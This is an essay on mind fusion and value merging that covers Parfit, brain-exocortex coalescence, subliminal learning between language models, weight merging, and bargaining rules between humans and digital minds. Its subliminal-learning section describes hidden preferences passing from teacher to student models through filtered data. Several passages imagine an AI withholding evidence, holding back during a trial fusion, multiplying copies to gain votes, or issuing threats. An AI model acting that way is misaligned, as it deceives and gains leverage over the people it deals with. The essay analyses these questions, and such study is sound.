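If Nora survives a change of values, she may still lose much of what makes survival worth wanting. Strohminger and Nichols's study of families suggests that other people lose a great deal too. The more a patient's morals had changed, the more their relationships had deteriorated, with a coefficient of 0.59. The coefficient fell to 0.06 once the study allowed for how much the patient seemed like someone else. This fits the idea that moral change damages relationships because it makes the patient seem like someone else, although a survey taken at one time can't prove which came first.

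Strohminger and Nichols suggest that memory may matter more to the patient than to the family, since someone who lost their past might feel lost in a way that their friends would hardly notice. A patient may also keep one kind of concern for their future self and lose another. If doctors told Jim before his operation that he would wake up with no conscience and in severe pain, he would probably dread the pain as his own, but he would be much less willing to let the man who woke up look after his children.

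Parfit discusses a case of this kind in *Reasons and Persons*. A young Russian with socialist ideals will one day inherit large estates, and he intends to give the land to the peasants. He fears that his ideals will fade, so he signs a document that will give the land away, which he can revoke only with his wife's consent. He asks her to promise never to consent, even if he later begs her to. He tells her that his ideals are essential to him, and that if he loses them, she should think of him as having ceased to exist.

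Parfit's Russian nobleman is the same man in middle age by any ordinary standard, but his wife could reasonably feel that he can't release her from a promise she made to his younger self. Parfit's approach explains her view without saying that anyone has died, because people can care about some psychological connections more than others. If someone cares most about their ideals, a merger that kept every memory and changed those ideals would preserve the person but lose much of what they wanted to preserve. Someone who cares most about enjoying more years of life would lose less.

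Counting memories would therefore be a poor test of whether a merger had gone well, and asking the person who merged might not be much better. People with dementia are often unaware of their condition, and Gilbert and colleagues say that patients with implants don't necessarily notice becoming estranged from themselves. Relatives may notice, but they are likely to be more forgiving of changes they approve of.

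Like the young Russian, Nora could write down the commitments she wanted to keep before each augmentation. Friends could compare the list with her later behavior, and she could arrange for the surgeons to stop if she had abandoned too many. But people also change their values for good reasons, and a better-informed Nora might find that some of her old commitments rested on mistakes. If she then asked her friends to ignore the list, they would have to decide whether she had learned something or the machine had changed her.

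## What happens to conflicting values when two minds become one

Nora's friends at least know which commitments were originally hers. If she fused with someone else, the person who woke up would inherit both people's commitments, some of which would conflict.

Parfit describes such a case in his 1971 paper. Two people's bodies grow into one while they are unconscious, and a single person wakes up who seems to remember living both lives. The new person can keep all the memories, but not all the desires. Parfit suggests three ways in which the desires might combine:

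- Compatible desires coexist. If one person likes Palladio and plans to visit Venice, and the other likes Giotto and plans to visit Padua, the new person has both tastes and both plans.
- Opposite desires of equal strength cancel out. Someone who hates red hair fuses with someone who loves it, and the result is indifference. A committed Labour voter and a committed Conservative become one floating voter.
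- When opposite desires differ in strength, the stronger one survives in a weaker form.

Parfit gives no numbers, but his idea is easier to test with them. The table gives each desire a strength between −1 and +1 and shows the result of combining the two people's desires under three rules.

| Desire | First person | Second person | Add | Average | Stronger one wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vote Labour (minus means Conservative) | +0.8 | −0.5 | +0.3 | +0.15 | +0.8 |
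| Be with red-haired people | −0.6 | +0.6 | 0 | 0 | A tie |
| See Venice | +0.7 | 0 | +0.7 | +0.35 | +0.7 |
| Help the poor | +0.6 | +0.4 | +1.0 | +0.5 | +0.6 |

Adding fits Parfit's examples best, because the wish to see Venice keeps its full strength, whereas averaging would weaken every desire that only one of the two people had. All three rules produce someone who prefers Labour, so the choice of rule matters only when that preference competes with something else. If it rains on election day and the wish to stay dry has a strength of 0.5, only the winner-takes-all rule produces someone who goes out to vote. The Labour partner would recognize that person's politics as their own, but none of the Conservative partner's politics would remain.

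Adding can't fully explain how desires combine, though. Parfit also imagines beings who fuse every autumn and divide every spring, so that eventually everyone alive is descended from everyone who lived before some earlier date. If their desires added up, any desire that two partners shared would grow each autumn without limit. If their desires averaged, the whole population would soon have the same desires, most of them weak. For example, suppose four beings have the same desire with strengths of +0.8, +0.4, −0.2 and −0.6, where a negative number means an aversion. If the first fused with the last and the middle two with each other, all of them would be at +0.1 after one autumn.

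Opposite desires also seem unlikely to cancel. A smoker who badly wants to quit and badly wants a cigarette is torn rather than indifferent. Many political disagreements are also partly about facts. If two voters both wanted to help the poor but disagreed about whether rent control does so, the person formed by fusing them would have both sets of evidence and might reach a firm conclusion. Cancelling is more plausible when the conflict is over things people care about for their own sake, since no evidence could settle it.

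Parfit rejects the idea that fusion is death, though he thinks it less absurd than the idea that division is death, because the person who wakes up after fusion isn't wholly like either of the originals. Many people welcome treatments that change their character and desires, and he says only "the very self-satisfied" would think of such changes as death.

### Marrying a machine

Parfit compares fusion to marriage. Someone about to fuse can have as much control over what the new person will do as someone about to marry has over what the couple will do. They can choose a partner just as carefully, and might even test their compatibility with a "trial fusion".

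Comparing fusion to marriage makes it sound a little safer than it is. Spouses keep their own desires, argue about them and sometimes divorce, but after fusion there is no separate partner left to object. The comparison is still fair in one respect when both partners are human, because they take the same kind of risk. A human and an AI often would not.

Suppose Nora is considering fusion with an AI that thinks a thousand times faster than she does. In the day she spends thinking it over, the AI has the equivalent of almost three years to work out which of her desires would survive. She would know far less about its desires, and most of what she knew might come from the AI itself. After the fusion, the AI half might also supply most of the thoughts, and so raise its own concerns more often than hers.

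An AI could also send a copy into the fusion and keep the original outside, so it would risk only a spare while Nora risked the only version of herself. Copies could also change which values prevail. If Nora opposed something at −0.8 and fused with three copies that each favored it at +0.5, adding the values would give +0.7 and averaging them would give about +0.18. Under the winner-takes-all rule, the result would be −0.8. That rule looks harsh between two people, but it can protect someone with one intense conviction from several milder opponents.

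Parfit assumes that the values on both sides weaken. If engineers built the AI so that its goals could not change, only Nora's values would weaken, and an AI goal fixed at +0.5 would stay there however strongly she had opposed it. Whether this is bad for her depends on the goal. An AI with an unchangeable commitment to respecting her wishes might be a safer partner than a flexible one.

A trial fusion would help only if Nora could leave it and judge the experience by her old values. The trial would also have to be representative of a permanent fusion, and an AI that knew it was on trial might hold back.

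### Joining two brains

In Parfit's story the bodies simply grow together. Sotala and Valpola (2012), in *Coalescing Minds*, try to explain how a brain could really join with another. Their proposal relies on an exocortex and has five main steps:

1. Surgeons connect an exocortex to a person's brain. The bundle of fibers between the two halves of a human brain has 200 to 250 million fibers, and Sotala and Valpola guess that joining minds would take at least millions of connections, well over a thousand times as many as Neuralink's implant has.
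2. The brain and the exocortex learn what each other's signals mean. At first the signals mean nothing, because each brain area has to discover by experience which of its own inputs they predict. Sotala and Valpola expect this to take days at the very least, and more probably months or years.
3. The two begin to attend to the same things, as the halves of an ordinary brain do.
4. Memories and skills gradually spread into the exocortex, much as long-term memories move from the hippocampus to the cortex. The person wouldn't notice, since people can't feel where in the brain their thinking happens.
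5. Two people link their exocortices. If these shared a standard interface, strangers could connect at once, just as strangers who speak the same language can talk.

The third step depends on a theory of attention called biased competition. When an area of the cortex receives an ambiguous signal, such as a shape that might be a face or a vase, the possible interpretations compete. Signals from neighboring areas favor one or the other, and the interpretation with more support wins. Since every area influences its neighbors, most of the cortex usually settles on the same object. If an exocortex followed the same rule and had enough connections to the brain, each could influence which interpretation wins in the other.

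The plan also assumes that the whole cortex works in much the same way, so engineers would need to copy only one basic procedure. This assumption has some support from experiments in which surgeons rerouted signals from the eyes to the hearing area in young animals, and that area began to represent what the animals saw. But Sotala and Valpola acknowledge that they skip most of the practical difficulties, and they are optimistic in calling the shortage of connections merely a matter of scaling up.

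Biased competition is a theory of how brains select what to attend to, and it may not apply to values. If desires did compete this way, the outcome would be closer to winner-takes-all than to Parfit's cancelling, but the winner would vary with the situation. The fused person would still be a floating voter, but might passionately support Labour after a day in a hospital waiting room and the Conservatives after opening a tax bill.

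Sotala and Valpola expect conflicting preferences to keep many minds apart. People with opposite ideologies might refuse to merge or even to share information, and someone who wants above all to remain a distinct person would refuse any partner. Other people might merge by mistake. For example, two minds that both want to promote communism might study it together and discover that one is a Leninist and the other a Maoist, or one might decide that communism doesn't work. Merging could also create preferences that neither mind had before and that nobody could have predicted.

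Minds with different but compatible goals would find it easier to merge. Someone devoted to Finland's economic interests could merge with someone devoted to Sweden's, because it is fairly easy to promote both. Merging with someone devoted to Uganda's would need more thought. Sotala and Valpola see such a merger as an alliance that neither side can betray, although separate minds might be able to get much the same result by bargaining.

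Sotala and Valpola suggest that the minds may wish to split if a merger goes wrong. This makes sense if the merger is partial. An exocortex might support several streams of conscious thought that draw on one store of memories, and the Leninist stream could then ask to leave. But Sotala and Valpola think that joining two brains directly would produce a single stream, the reverse of what happens when surgeons cut the connections between the halves of a brain. The result would be one person with mixed feelings, with no separate Leninist to ask for a split. Cutting the links would produce two minds again, but not necessarily the original two, since each half would have spent years learning from the other. Sotala and Valpola leave open whether splitting would cause serious damage after a certain point.

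They also suggest that longer and deeper integration may reduce the risk of conflict. If so, the mergers with the fewest conflicts would also be the hardest to reverse, and neither partner could know in advance whose preferences would be given up to avoid conflict.

### Taking the knowledge and leaving the values

Many people would want a partner's knowledge but not their values. Sotala and Valpola describe an economist who merges with a physicist and notices a connection between their fields that neither could have seen alone. The economist doesn't need the physicist's religion or politics. Sotala and Valpola think that copying part of an exocortex might transfer memories and skills without all the desires that went with them, but they list this among their open questions.

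Nobody can yet test what happens to conflicting values when brains merge, but researchers have found that one language model can pick up another's preferences from data that appear unrelated to them, which they call subliminal learning. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the experimental design that Cloud and colleagues introduced in 2025. Researchers tell a "teacher" model that it loves cats and thinks about them all the time, then ask it to continue lists of random numbers. They discard any answer that contains anything except numbers. They then train a "student" model on the remaining lists, without showing it the instruction about cats, and ask for its favorite animal. Some students choose cats and even answer in the style of a cat lover, with replies such as "Purrfect!"

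The effect can be fragile. Nief and colleagues trained their students with LoRA, a common method that leaves the original model unchanged and trains an add-on. A preference for cats transferred best with a small add-on and a preference for eagles with a larger one, while a preference for dolphins didn't transfer at all. When they trained the whole model, the effect vanished. It also depended on the student's standing instructions. In one series of tests, the original model named wolves 8.9 percent of the time, and a student of a wolf-loving teacher named them 50.4 percent of the time. Without the instructions used in training, the student's rate fell to 12.9 percent.

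In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) later produced the effect without LoRA, by training whole models. They also produced it between models that started from different random weights or had different designs. They counted how often a student preferred its teacher's animal more strongly than any of the comparison students, whose teachers had no such preference.

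| Relation between teacher and student | Runs in which the student beat every comparison student | Median gain in those runs (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Same starting weights, training data in a different order | 47% | 6.0 |
| Different starting weights and order | 19% | 0.8 |
| Different design | 14% | 2.5 |

The first three rows come from small models called Pythia, and the last comes from pairing Pythia with another model family. The strongest transfers between different Pythia models often required so much training that the students became worse at ordinary language. So a model can pass on a preference to an unrelated model through numbers alone, but the transfer is far more reliable between near-copies.

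Influence can also be lopsided. In another experiment, the students learned from the probabilities a teacher assigned to each possible next word. The smallest Pythia model passed its preference for bears to every larger model tested as a student, the largest about 18 times its size, but acquired little from any of them. Tang and colleagues conclude that passing on a preference and acquiring one are separate abilities. So Nora couldn't assume that a partner she could easily influence would influence her just as much, or that the larger mind would always prevail.

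The student may not even acquire the teacher's value. In *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities*, Amjith, Hamidieh and colleagues (2026) trained some students on numbers from teachers that loved cats and others on numbers from teachers that hated them. When asked which animal they loved, students of the cat lovers named cats in 42 percent of answers and students of the cat haters in 39 percent, compared with 8 percent for the original model. The cat haters' students had apparently learned that cats were important but not that they were bad. The result was different for the color crimson, which students named as a favorite in 3 percent of answers when their teachers hated it and 65 percent when their teachers loved it.

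If something similar happened between brains, a person could pick up their partner's preoccupations from a shared memory but have a different attitude to them. If the partner was obsessed with an enemy, the person might become fascinated by that enemy, or even fond of him.

In the closest experiment to Parfit's puzzle, each teacher model had two favorite colors. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (Zhao and Zhong, 2026) trained student models on numbers generated by 100 such teachers. Half of the color pairs pushed the teacher's internal activity in similar directions, and the other half in opposing directions. Compared with a student whose teacher had two unspecified favorite colors, students became more likely to name one color and less likely to name the other in 22 percent of the similar pairs and 58 percent of the opposing pairs.

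This looks more like one desire prevailing than two opposing desires both weakening. But the test is imperfect, because loving two colors is not a contradiction and both preferences came from the same teacher.

Zhao and Zhong also found that students often shifted toward something close to the teacher's preference instead of the preference itself. Students of a teacher that preferred vermilion became only about 1.2 times as likely as comparison students to answer "vermilion", but roughly 50,000 times as likely to answer "red", from a tiny starting probability. The original model's overwhelming preference for blue also weakened early in training in students of 29 of the 30 teachers. A mind that takes in large amounts of another's output may therefore lose some of its old preferences without adopting the other's.

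Even feedback can transmit a preference. In *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a student model wrote invented syllables or numbers and trained only on its own writing, which was scored by a judge model that had a hidden preference for one animal. The student's preference shifted toward that animal, compared with a student whose judge preferred a different one. The paper reports no detectable shift when the judge came from a different model than the student. An exocortex that only marked some of Nora's thoughts as promising might influence her in the same way, especially if it had learned to work like her brain.

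The effect could be weaker in brains than in these models, because no two people start from the same wiring and brains don't learn by the same procedure. It could also be stronger, because the connections in a coalescence would run for years and carry far more than numbers. The experiments show that removing every explicit mention of a value from shared information may not keep the value out, but they can't show how much of a partner's outlook Nora would absorb.

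### What happens when engineers average two models

Engineers can already combine two trained AI models into one. They usually start with two versions of the same model that were trained further in different ways. Each adjustable number, or weight, in one version therefore corresponds to a weight in the other. The simplest method is to average each pair of weights.

Averaging tends to undo changes, as it does in Parfit's red hair example. If training raised a weight by 0.8 in one version and lowered it by 0.5 in the other, the average is only 0.15 above the starting point. *Decentralized Instruction Tuning* (2026) compared a merged model with one trained on all the material together. After six rounds of training, the merged model was about a third as far from the shared starting point as the other model. It still did better on new tasks, so a smaller change in the weights need not mean weaker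 abilities, and may not mean weaker dispositions either.

*TIES-Merging* (2023) introduced another method, which resolves conflicts instead of averaging them. As *What Matters for Model Merging at Scale?* (2024) explains, engineers first discard the smallest changes. For each weight, they then add up the remaining changes and average only those with the same sign as the total. The two-model version in *SimMerge* (2026) keeps only the larger of two conflicting changes, so +0.8 and −0.5 give +0.8.

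Engineers who merge models therefore have to choose between something like Parfit's rule and winner-takes-all, and the models themselves don't determine which to use. But these rules apply to single weights. A disposition such as kindness presumably depends on a great many weights, so a merge could preserve some of them and override others.

The best evidence about whole dispositions comes from Sun, Baek and Kim's *Personality Vector* (2025). They trained versions of a language model to be high or low in each of five personality traits, such as extraversion and agreeableness. They then subtracted the original model's weights from a trained version's to get a "personality vector", which they could add back to the original in any amount. Another AI system scored the resulting model's answers to interview questions on a five-point scale.

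When Sun and colleagues added the vector for one trait at a time, the correlation between the amount added and the resulting score was above 0.9, and agreeableness could range from 1.1 to 4.9. When they added vectors for all five traits at once, the average correlation fell to about 0.58. Randomly dropping half of the changes and enlarging the rest raised it to about 0.65. They attribute the lower correlation to interference, since the vectors overlapped considerably. However, they also had to add much less of each vector, because larger totals made the model worse at following instructions, and the narrower range could have lowered the correlation by itself.

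Being outgoing is compatible with being conscientious, yet adding both traits made each harder to control. Parfit's first rule, that compatible desires simply coexist, may therefore be too optimistic.

Sun and colleagues never combined the high and low versions of the same trait, which would have been the closest match to merging a Labour voter with a Conservative, but they did try subtraction. If a trait and its opposite lie on a single scale, as the strengths from −1 to +1 imply, subtracting low agreeableness should make a model more agreeable. They write that subtracting the low vectors raised the scores, but their table shows lower scores for all five traits, with agreeableness falling from 4.24 to 3.60. Subtraction also seemed to damage the model's general ability to hold a conversation. A trait and its opposite may share too much for one to cancel the other neatly.

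*Stable and Explainable Personality Trait Evaluation in Large Language Models* (2026) proves a mathematical limit on combining two traits by adding both to a model's internal activity. Under certain assumptions, if the traits point in opposing directions, the model cannot fully express both, however the strength of the second is adjusted.

Mergers between more compatible models can go well. The survey *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* (2026) reports that blends of two models trained on human ratings often score higher than either original on overall measures of what people prefer. A merge can work even when the models contribute unequally. *SafeMERGE* (2025) combined models trained for a task such as mathematics with a version trained to refuse harmful requests. The best balance of skill and safety generally came when the safer version contributed only 10 to 40 percent.

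A few results suggest that merging can change a model's knowledge and its dispositions independently. *BYOL* (2026) merged a general model with versions trained on Chichewa and Māori. The merged models became better at the new language, and their bias and toxicity scores stayed almost the same as the general model's, at least on tests in English. *Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off* (2025) merged instruction-trained models with their versions from before that training. Safety scores on a test of toxic language fell toward the earlier versions' level, while one model's score on a test of hazardous knowledge stayed between 60 and 62 percent throughout.

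The Chichewa result is more encouraging for someone like the economist, because the merged mind gained a skill without a measurable change in its manners. In the other study, the two versions probably already knew much the same things, so there was little knowledge to move. But a language is an easy case, because there is little reason to expect Chichewa grammar to make a model more toxic. A lawyer's or a soldier's expertise might include habits of judgment that are hard to separate from what they care about.

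Weight merging is a better guide to merging uploads than to merging brains. Two emulations of Ruth made from the same scan would have matching parts, so engineers could try to combine them after a year apart. If one had made peace with her brother and the other had quarreled with him again, averaging might leave her with milder feelings about him, while a winner-takes-all rule might keep whichever feelings were stronger. Ruth's and her brother's brains grew separately, so they have no matching parts to average. The two brains would have to learn each other's signals, as Sotala and Valpola propose, and neither sibling could be sure what else their brain was learning.

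## How separate human and digital minds could trade or pool values

Ruth and her brother could avoid that risk by leaving their brains unconnected and making an agreement. Humans and digital minds could do the same, either through a trade or by pooling their values. In a trade, each side does something that serves the other's values while keeping its own. In pooling, both sides adopt a joint goal and leave decisions to something that pursues it, such as an AI they own together. Pooling can weaken or override either side's values, as fusion does in Parfit's story, but the original parties still exist afterward and can object.

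### Moral trade

*Moral Trade* (Ord 2015) describes deals that people can make only because their moral views differ. In one example, Victoria is a vegetarian because farm animals suffer. Her friend Paul gives 10 percent of his income to fight global poverty but thinks animals don't matter morally. Victoria, who has been giving about $100 a year to poverty charities, agrees to give 1 percent of her income if Paul stops eating meat. For a small inconvenience, Paul gets several hundred dollars a year for the poor. Victoria roughly doubles her effect on animal suffering at a modest cost, and both keep their moral views.

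Humans and digital minds might have even more to offer each other, because they could want very different things. *Convergence and Compromise*, an essay from Forethought, a research group that studies the arrival of advanced AI, points out that some groups might care specially about our own solar system while others don't mind where their resources are. If most humans were in the first group and most digital minds in the second, humans could keep the solar system and digital minds could have distant galaxies. Similar values can make trade harder. Two people who think worship matters most but worship different gods have little to exchange, while either could make a deal with someone who mainly cares about the environment.

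Sometimes the same resources can satisfy both sides. If one group cares only about bliss and another mainly about wisdom, they could build a society whose members have plenty of both. Forethought doubts that this would work if each side wanted as much as possible of one very particular thing.

Large groups can also gain by pooling resources for something they all value. Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal* imagines a million people who each own a galaxy and can fill it either with simulations of themselves or with a shared good that everyone values. Suppose each person values a galaxy of their own simulations a thousand times as much as a galaxy of the shared good. Acting alone, each would choose the simulations. But if everyone chose the shared good, each would give up a galaxy worth 1,000 to them and get a million galaxies worth 1 each.

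Ord thinks the main practical obstacle is trust. Victoria has to believe that Paul isn't secretly eating meat and that he wouldn't have given it up anyway. It may become easier to trust that the other side is keeping its word. Bostrom and Shulman (2023), in *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society*, suggest that two parties that distrust each other could jointly build a "treaty bot", an AI that enforces their agreement. This fails if one side can hide a flaw that the other can't detect. The less capable side could design the bot and let the more capable side inspect it, but humans dealing with much smarter digital minds might not be able to build a good enough one.

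A treaty bot wouldn't help with the second kind of trust, because it can't observe what Paul would have done without the deal. The problem would be worse with AIs if their makers could choose what the AIs wanted. Ord worries that someone who thinks animals don't matter might start eating meat, hoping others will pay them to stop. A company could build an AI that wanted to do something most people hated, and then charge those people to stop it.

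Threats could turn trade into extortion. In Forethought's example, Alice doesn't care about animals and threatens to mistreat a great many of them unless Bob, who does care, gives her resources. Whether or not Bob agrees, he will probably think the world is worse than it would be without Alice. Forethought thinks that carrying out even a small share of such threats could destroy much of the future's value.

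Trade might also change people's values in the long run. Ord cites Aristotle's view that people become just by doing just things, even if they start for the wrong reasons. After ten years without meat, Paul might start to care about animals. Victoria would be delighted, but Paul never agreed to that change.

### Adding up two sets of values

If two sides pool their values, the joint agent needs a rule for cases where they disagree. The best-known rule comes from the economist John Harsanyi. It represents each side's preferences by a utility function, which gives every outcome a number such that the side always prefers the gamble with the highest average number. Harsanyi's theorem assumes that:

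- both sides and the joint agent all choose in this consistent way
- they agree on the probabilities
- if both sides prefer one option to another, so does the joint agent.

The joint agent must then act as if it were maximizing a weighted sum, *W* = *aH* + *bD*, where *H* is the human side's utility, *D* is the digital side's, and *a* and *b* are fixed weights.

The theorem doesn't determine the weights. Shulman and Bostrom (2020), in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, explain that a utility function measures the strength of a preference only relative to the same agent's other preferences. Suppose humans assign a utility of 10 to a forest and 0 to a data center, while an AI assigns them 0 and 8. With equal weights, the joint agent keeps the forest. If a programmer doubled all the AI's utilities, the AI would make the same choices on its own, but the joint agent would choose the data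 center, which would now score 16.

People face the same problem with each other, but they can compare faces, voices and how much someone will give up. Such signs are a poor guide to an AI that can produce any expression its designers like. One solution is to give both sides an equal say by rescaling their utilities, for example so that each side's worst outcome scores 0 and its best scores 1, which would make the forest and the data center tie.

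Shulman and Bostrom find three faults with equal-say methods. The methods might give a digital thermostat as much weight as a complex mind. They ignore emotion and other cues people use to judge how much someone wants something. They also give powerful parties no more than weak ones, so a powerful party that could do well alone may refuse to join. The first fault is especially awkward for a mixed population, because anyone who wanted more influence could build many such simple systems.

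### What each side could get alone

Bargaining theory accounts for unequal power by starting from what each side would get without an agreement, which might be the expected result of a fight. Tomasik argues in *Gains from Trade through Compromise* that rivals with different values can often expect to do better by compromising than by fighting for everything. For example, if a war would destroy 10 of 100 units and the digital side had an 80 percent chance of winning the remaining 90, it could expect 72 units and humans 18. Both would do better with a peaceful split of 76 to 24.

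Many other splits would also beat war. In 1950 the mathematician John Nash proposed a way to choose among them, which is to pick the deal that maximizes the product of the two sides' gains over their fallbacks:

(human utility − human fallback) × (digital utility − digital fallback)

Nash showed that this is the only rule that meets four conditions. No other possible deal would help one side without hurting the other, sides in the same situation are treated the same, the scale of each side's utility doesn't matter, and removing options that wouldn't have been chosen doesn't change the result. The third condition avoids the problem with the forest. Doubling all the AI's numbers doubles the product for every possible deal, so the same deal still has the highest product.

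Suppose humans and digital minds have 100 units to divide, and each side's utility is the number of units it gets. If humans could get 10 without an agreement and digital minds could get 50, an agreement would create 40 extra units. The product of the two sides' gains is largest when they split these equally, so humans get 10 + 20 = 30 and digital minds get 50 + 20 = 70.

| Human fallback | Digital fallback | Extra units from a deal | Humans get | Digital minds get |
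|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 50 | 40 | 30 | 70 |
| 10 | 80 | 10 | 15 | 85 |
| 0 | 50 | 50 | 25 | 75 |

Humans can look after themselves as well in the second row as in the first, but their share is half as large because digital minds need them less. Each unit that the digital side adds to its fallback reduces the human share by half a unit. The third row shows why digital minds might make threats. If they could credibly threaten to leave humans with nothing, they would gain 5 units without having to carry out the threat.

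Shulman and Bostrom say that bargaining of this kind comes "perilously close" to might makes right, and that it gives no guidance to people who want to help the weak regardless of their power. It is therefore more useful for predicting which deals would last than for judging which are fair. It also gives humans a reason to bargain early, while digital minds still need them. But the deal would have to remain binding after digital minds' position without a deal had improved. A treaty bot would be most useful at that point, but also hardest for humans to check.

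The example may make the conflict look worse than it would be, because it assumes that the hundredth unit is worth as much to humans as the first. Shulman and Bostrom compare three options: giving everything to humans, giving everything to digital minds that are extremely good at turning resources into well-being, or giving 99.99 percent to those minds and 0.01 percent to humans. The third option would take almost nothing from the digital minds, and Shulman and Bostrom expect such a society to be so rich that humans might still get more than 90 percent of the benefit of having everything.

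However, being easily satisfied is a disadvantage under Nash's rule. If neither side had a fallback and human utility grew only with the square root of the human share, humans would get about 33 units instead of 50.

### Why the better forecaster gains weight

Harsanyi's fixed weights depend on the two sides agreeing about the probabilities. In *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning*, Critch (2017) worked out what an efficient joint policy must do when the two sides disagree. A policy is efficient here if no other policy looks better to one side, by that side's own beliefs, without looking worse to the other by its beliefs.

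In Critch's example, Alice and Bob own a robot that will divide a cake. Alice is 90 percent sure that the cake will look red to the robot, and Bob is 90 percent sure that it will look green. Neither cares about the color. Each values a whole cake at 30, half a cake at 20 and no cake at 0. If the robot always cuts the cake in half, each gets 20. If it gives the whole cake to Alice when it sees red and to Bob when it sees green, each expects 0.9 × 30 = 27, so both prefer this arrangement. In effect they have made a bet, and Critch proves that no robot that gives fixed weights to Alice's and Bob's values could carry it out.

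More generally, an efficient joint agent must use each side's own beliefs to judge how well an action would serve that side's goals. It must also multiply each side's starting weight by the probability that side had given to everything the agent has observed so far. Any starting weights can produce an efficient policy, even one that ignores one side, so the parties still have to bargain over the weights.

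Suppose Nora and an AI pool their values with equal weights. The AI assigned a probability of 0.9 to something that then happens, and Nora assigned it 0.3, so the ratio of their weights becomes 3 to 1 in the AI's favor. After five such observations the ratio is 3⁵, or 243 to 1, and Nora's share has fallen from 50 percent to 0.4 percent. If they then disagreed, the joint agent would do what she wanted only when the choice mattered more than 243 times as much to her as to the AI, on whatever scale they had agreed.

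People usually defer to a better forecaster about facts, but here Nora also loses influence over the joint agent's goals, although predicting badly doesn't make her values any worse. The observations needn't concern anything important. *Servant of Many Masters* (Critch and Russell, 2017) compares the process to a $100 bet on whether Michael Jackson was born in 1958 or 1959, which can matter to two people only because they have bet on it.

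Nora might happily sign such an agreement. If the question has only two possible answers, she gives the other answer a probability of 0.7 and the AI gives it 0.1. She expects the first observation to raise her share of the weight from 50 percent to about 69 percent on average, and the AI expects the same increase for itself.

Nora could keep her values from losing weight by adopting the AI's forecasts before they make the deal. Both would then give every observation the same probability, and Critch's rule would reduce to Harsanyi's fixed weights. This would often be sensible, because someone who knows that the AI is a much better forecaster has little reason to stick to a probability of 0.3. Critch, however, assumes that the parties know each other's beliefs and still keep their own. Forethought expects superintelligent advice to make differences in expectations less common.

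But Nora has to trust the forecasts, and an AI that wanted more weight could withhold its best evidence until she had signed. Critch suggests that a party might trade some of its starting weight for the other's information, and lists both this trade and honest reporting as unsolved problems.

Nora could also give up efficiency and insist on fixed weights, or on a minimum share that no observation could reduce. Both sides would expect to lose something, as Alice and Bob would if they always halved the cake, but Nora would be insured against her own overconfidence. Democracies similarly let people keep their votes even when their predictions turn out to be wrong.

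Critch's result also assumes that the parties choose the whole policy at the start and stick to it. Critch and Russell note that such a contract works only if both sides will uphold it after they know who won the bets. By the fifth observation, Nora would want to leave. Ordinary trade is safer for her in this respect because each bet would need her consent. She could still lose a series of bets with the AI, but she could stop after the second.

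### What a copy should count for

The results of all these rules depend on the number of parties, which digital minds could increase by copying themselves. Suppose one human and one AI have equal weights in Harsanyi's sum. If the AI makes 99 copies and each copy counts equally, the human's share of the weight falls from 50 percent to just under 1 percent. Nash's rule has the same weakness. In the example with fallbacks of 10 and 50, humans got half of the 40 extra units. If the digital side had negotiated as four separate parties with the same total fallback, each of the five parties would have got 8 extra units, leaving humans with 18 units instead of 30. In politics, *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) warns that "one AI instance, one vote" would give most power to whichever digital beings copied themselves fastest.

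A version of the problem arises even before any copies exist. In Briggs and Nolan's *Utility Monsters for the Fission Age*, six people share a cherry pie. One slice, a sixth of the pie, gives anyone 32 units of enjoyment, and each further slice adds half as much as the one before. Equal slices seem best until the group learns from one guest that doctors will divide that guest into a hundred people next week. On Lewis's view, such people were separate all along, so a hundred people are already sitting in that chair. If they got the whole pie, each of the hundred would gain 31 units, or 3,100 in total, while the other five guests would lose 160 in total.

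The hundred have this claim even if they will digest the pie long before the operation. By the same reasoning, someone could demand a hundred times the weight just by booking a procedure to upload themselves and make a hundred copies.

Briggs and Nolan derive this result from Lewis's view and the moral assumptions that people should maximize total welfare and calculate it by adding up each person's welfare. They think the most promising change for someone who wants to keep Lewis's view is to add up the welfare of person-stages, or people at particular times. The guest has only one stage at the table, and so gets one share. But some philosophers think a life that starts badly and improves is better than one with the same moments in reverse, and simple addition would miss this difference. Briggs and Nolan reply that how well someone is doing at one time might depend partly on the rest of their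 life.

Counting stages rules out the guest's advance claim, but it doesn't help once the copies exist. A hundred people would then have stages of their own, and each could claim a slice of the next pie.

It may also be hard to tell how many digital minds there are. *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds* (2026) uses the term for the most likely candidates for rights and welfare, and regards them as still largely hypothetical. *How to Count AIs* (2026) proposes counting AI agents by looking for coherent bundles of beliefs and desires. Copying complicates this, because a copy may include only an agent's trained weights, or its standing instructions as well, or its whole conversation so far. *Futures with Digital Minds* (2025) mentions other difficulties, such as memories that merge and copies that run only occasionally. Any rule that gave power to each separate mind would reward owners for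 making their systems look like more minds.

Bostrom and Shulman hold that running the same conscious program twice produces twice as much experience, so pain in two identical copies would be twice as bad as pain in one. Yoshizawa and Kanai also treat copies as separate candidates for welfare, but say that they have the same interests as long as their contents match. If two identical copies want the same law, the second adds no new interest to the debate about it. Someone could therefore count both copies when deciding how to treat them, but only one when deciding who should govern.

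Shulman and Bostrom suggest that anyone who makes duplicates might have to share their own voting power with them. An AI and its 99 copies would then share one vote. They test such rules by asking whether humans would accept them if humans could copy themselves. This rule seems to pass, since few people would want elections to depend on who could afford the most clones. They also suggest limiting reproduction through permits, or requiring creators to post a bond large enough to support their offspring. Bostrom and Shulman add that governments might limit the political power of illegally produced copies.

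Sharing one vote among a hundred copies is fair while the copies agree. After twenty years apart, they might be as different as siblings, yet each would still have only a hundredth of a vote, even though it never chose to be created. Governments could increase each copy's share as it diverged from the others, but then anyone who made a hundred copies and waited would get a hundred votes in the end. If copies eventually become full citizens, a lasting solution has to limit how many copies people can make.

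Limiting copies or making them share votes wouldn't settle every claim digital minds might have. *Questions about and Objections to 'Sharing the World with Digital Minds' (2020)* objects that Shulman and Bostrom seem to conflate two ways in which digital minds might outweigh humans. Many copies might outweigh a human collectively, though each may have no stronger claim than the human does. But a single digital mind might also benefit far more than a human from the same resources. For instance, if it ran a thousand times as fast as a brain, it could live through a thousand years in one calendar year.

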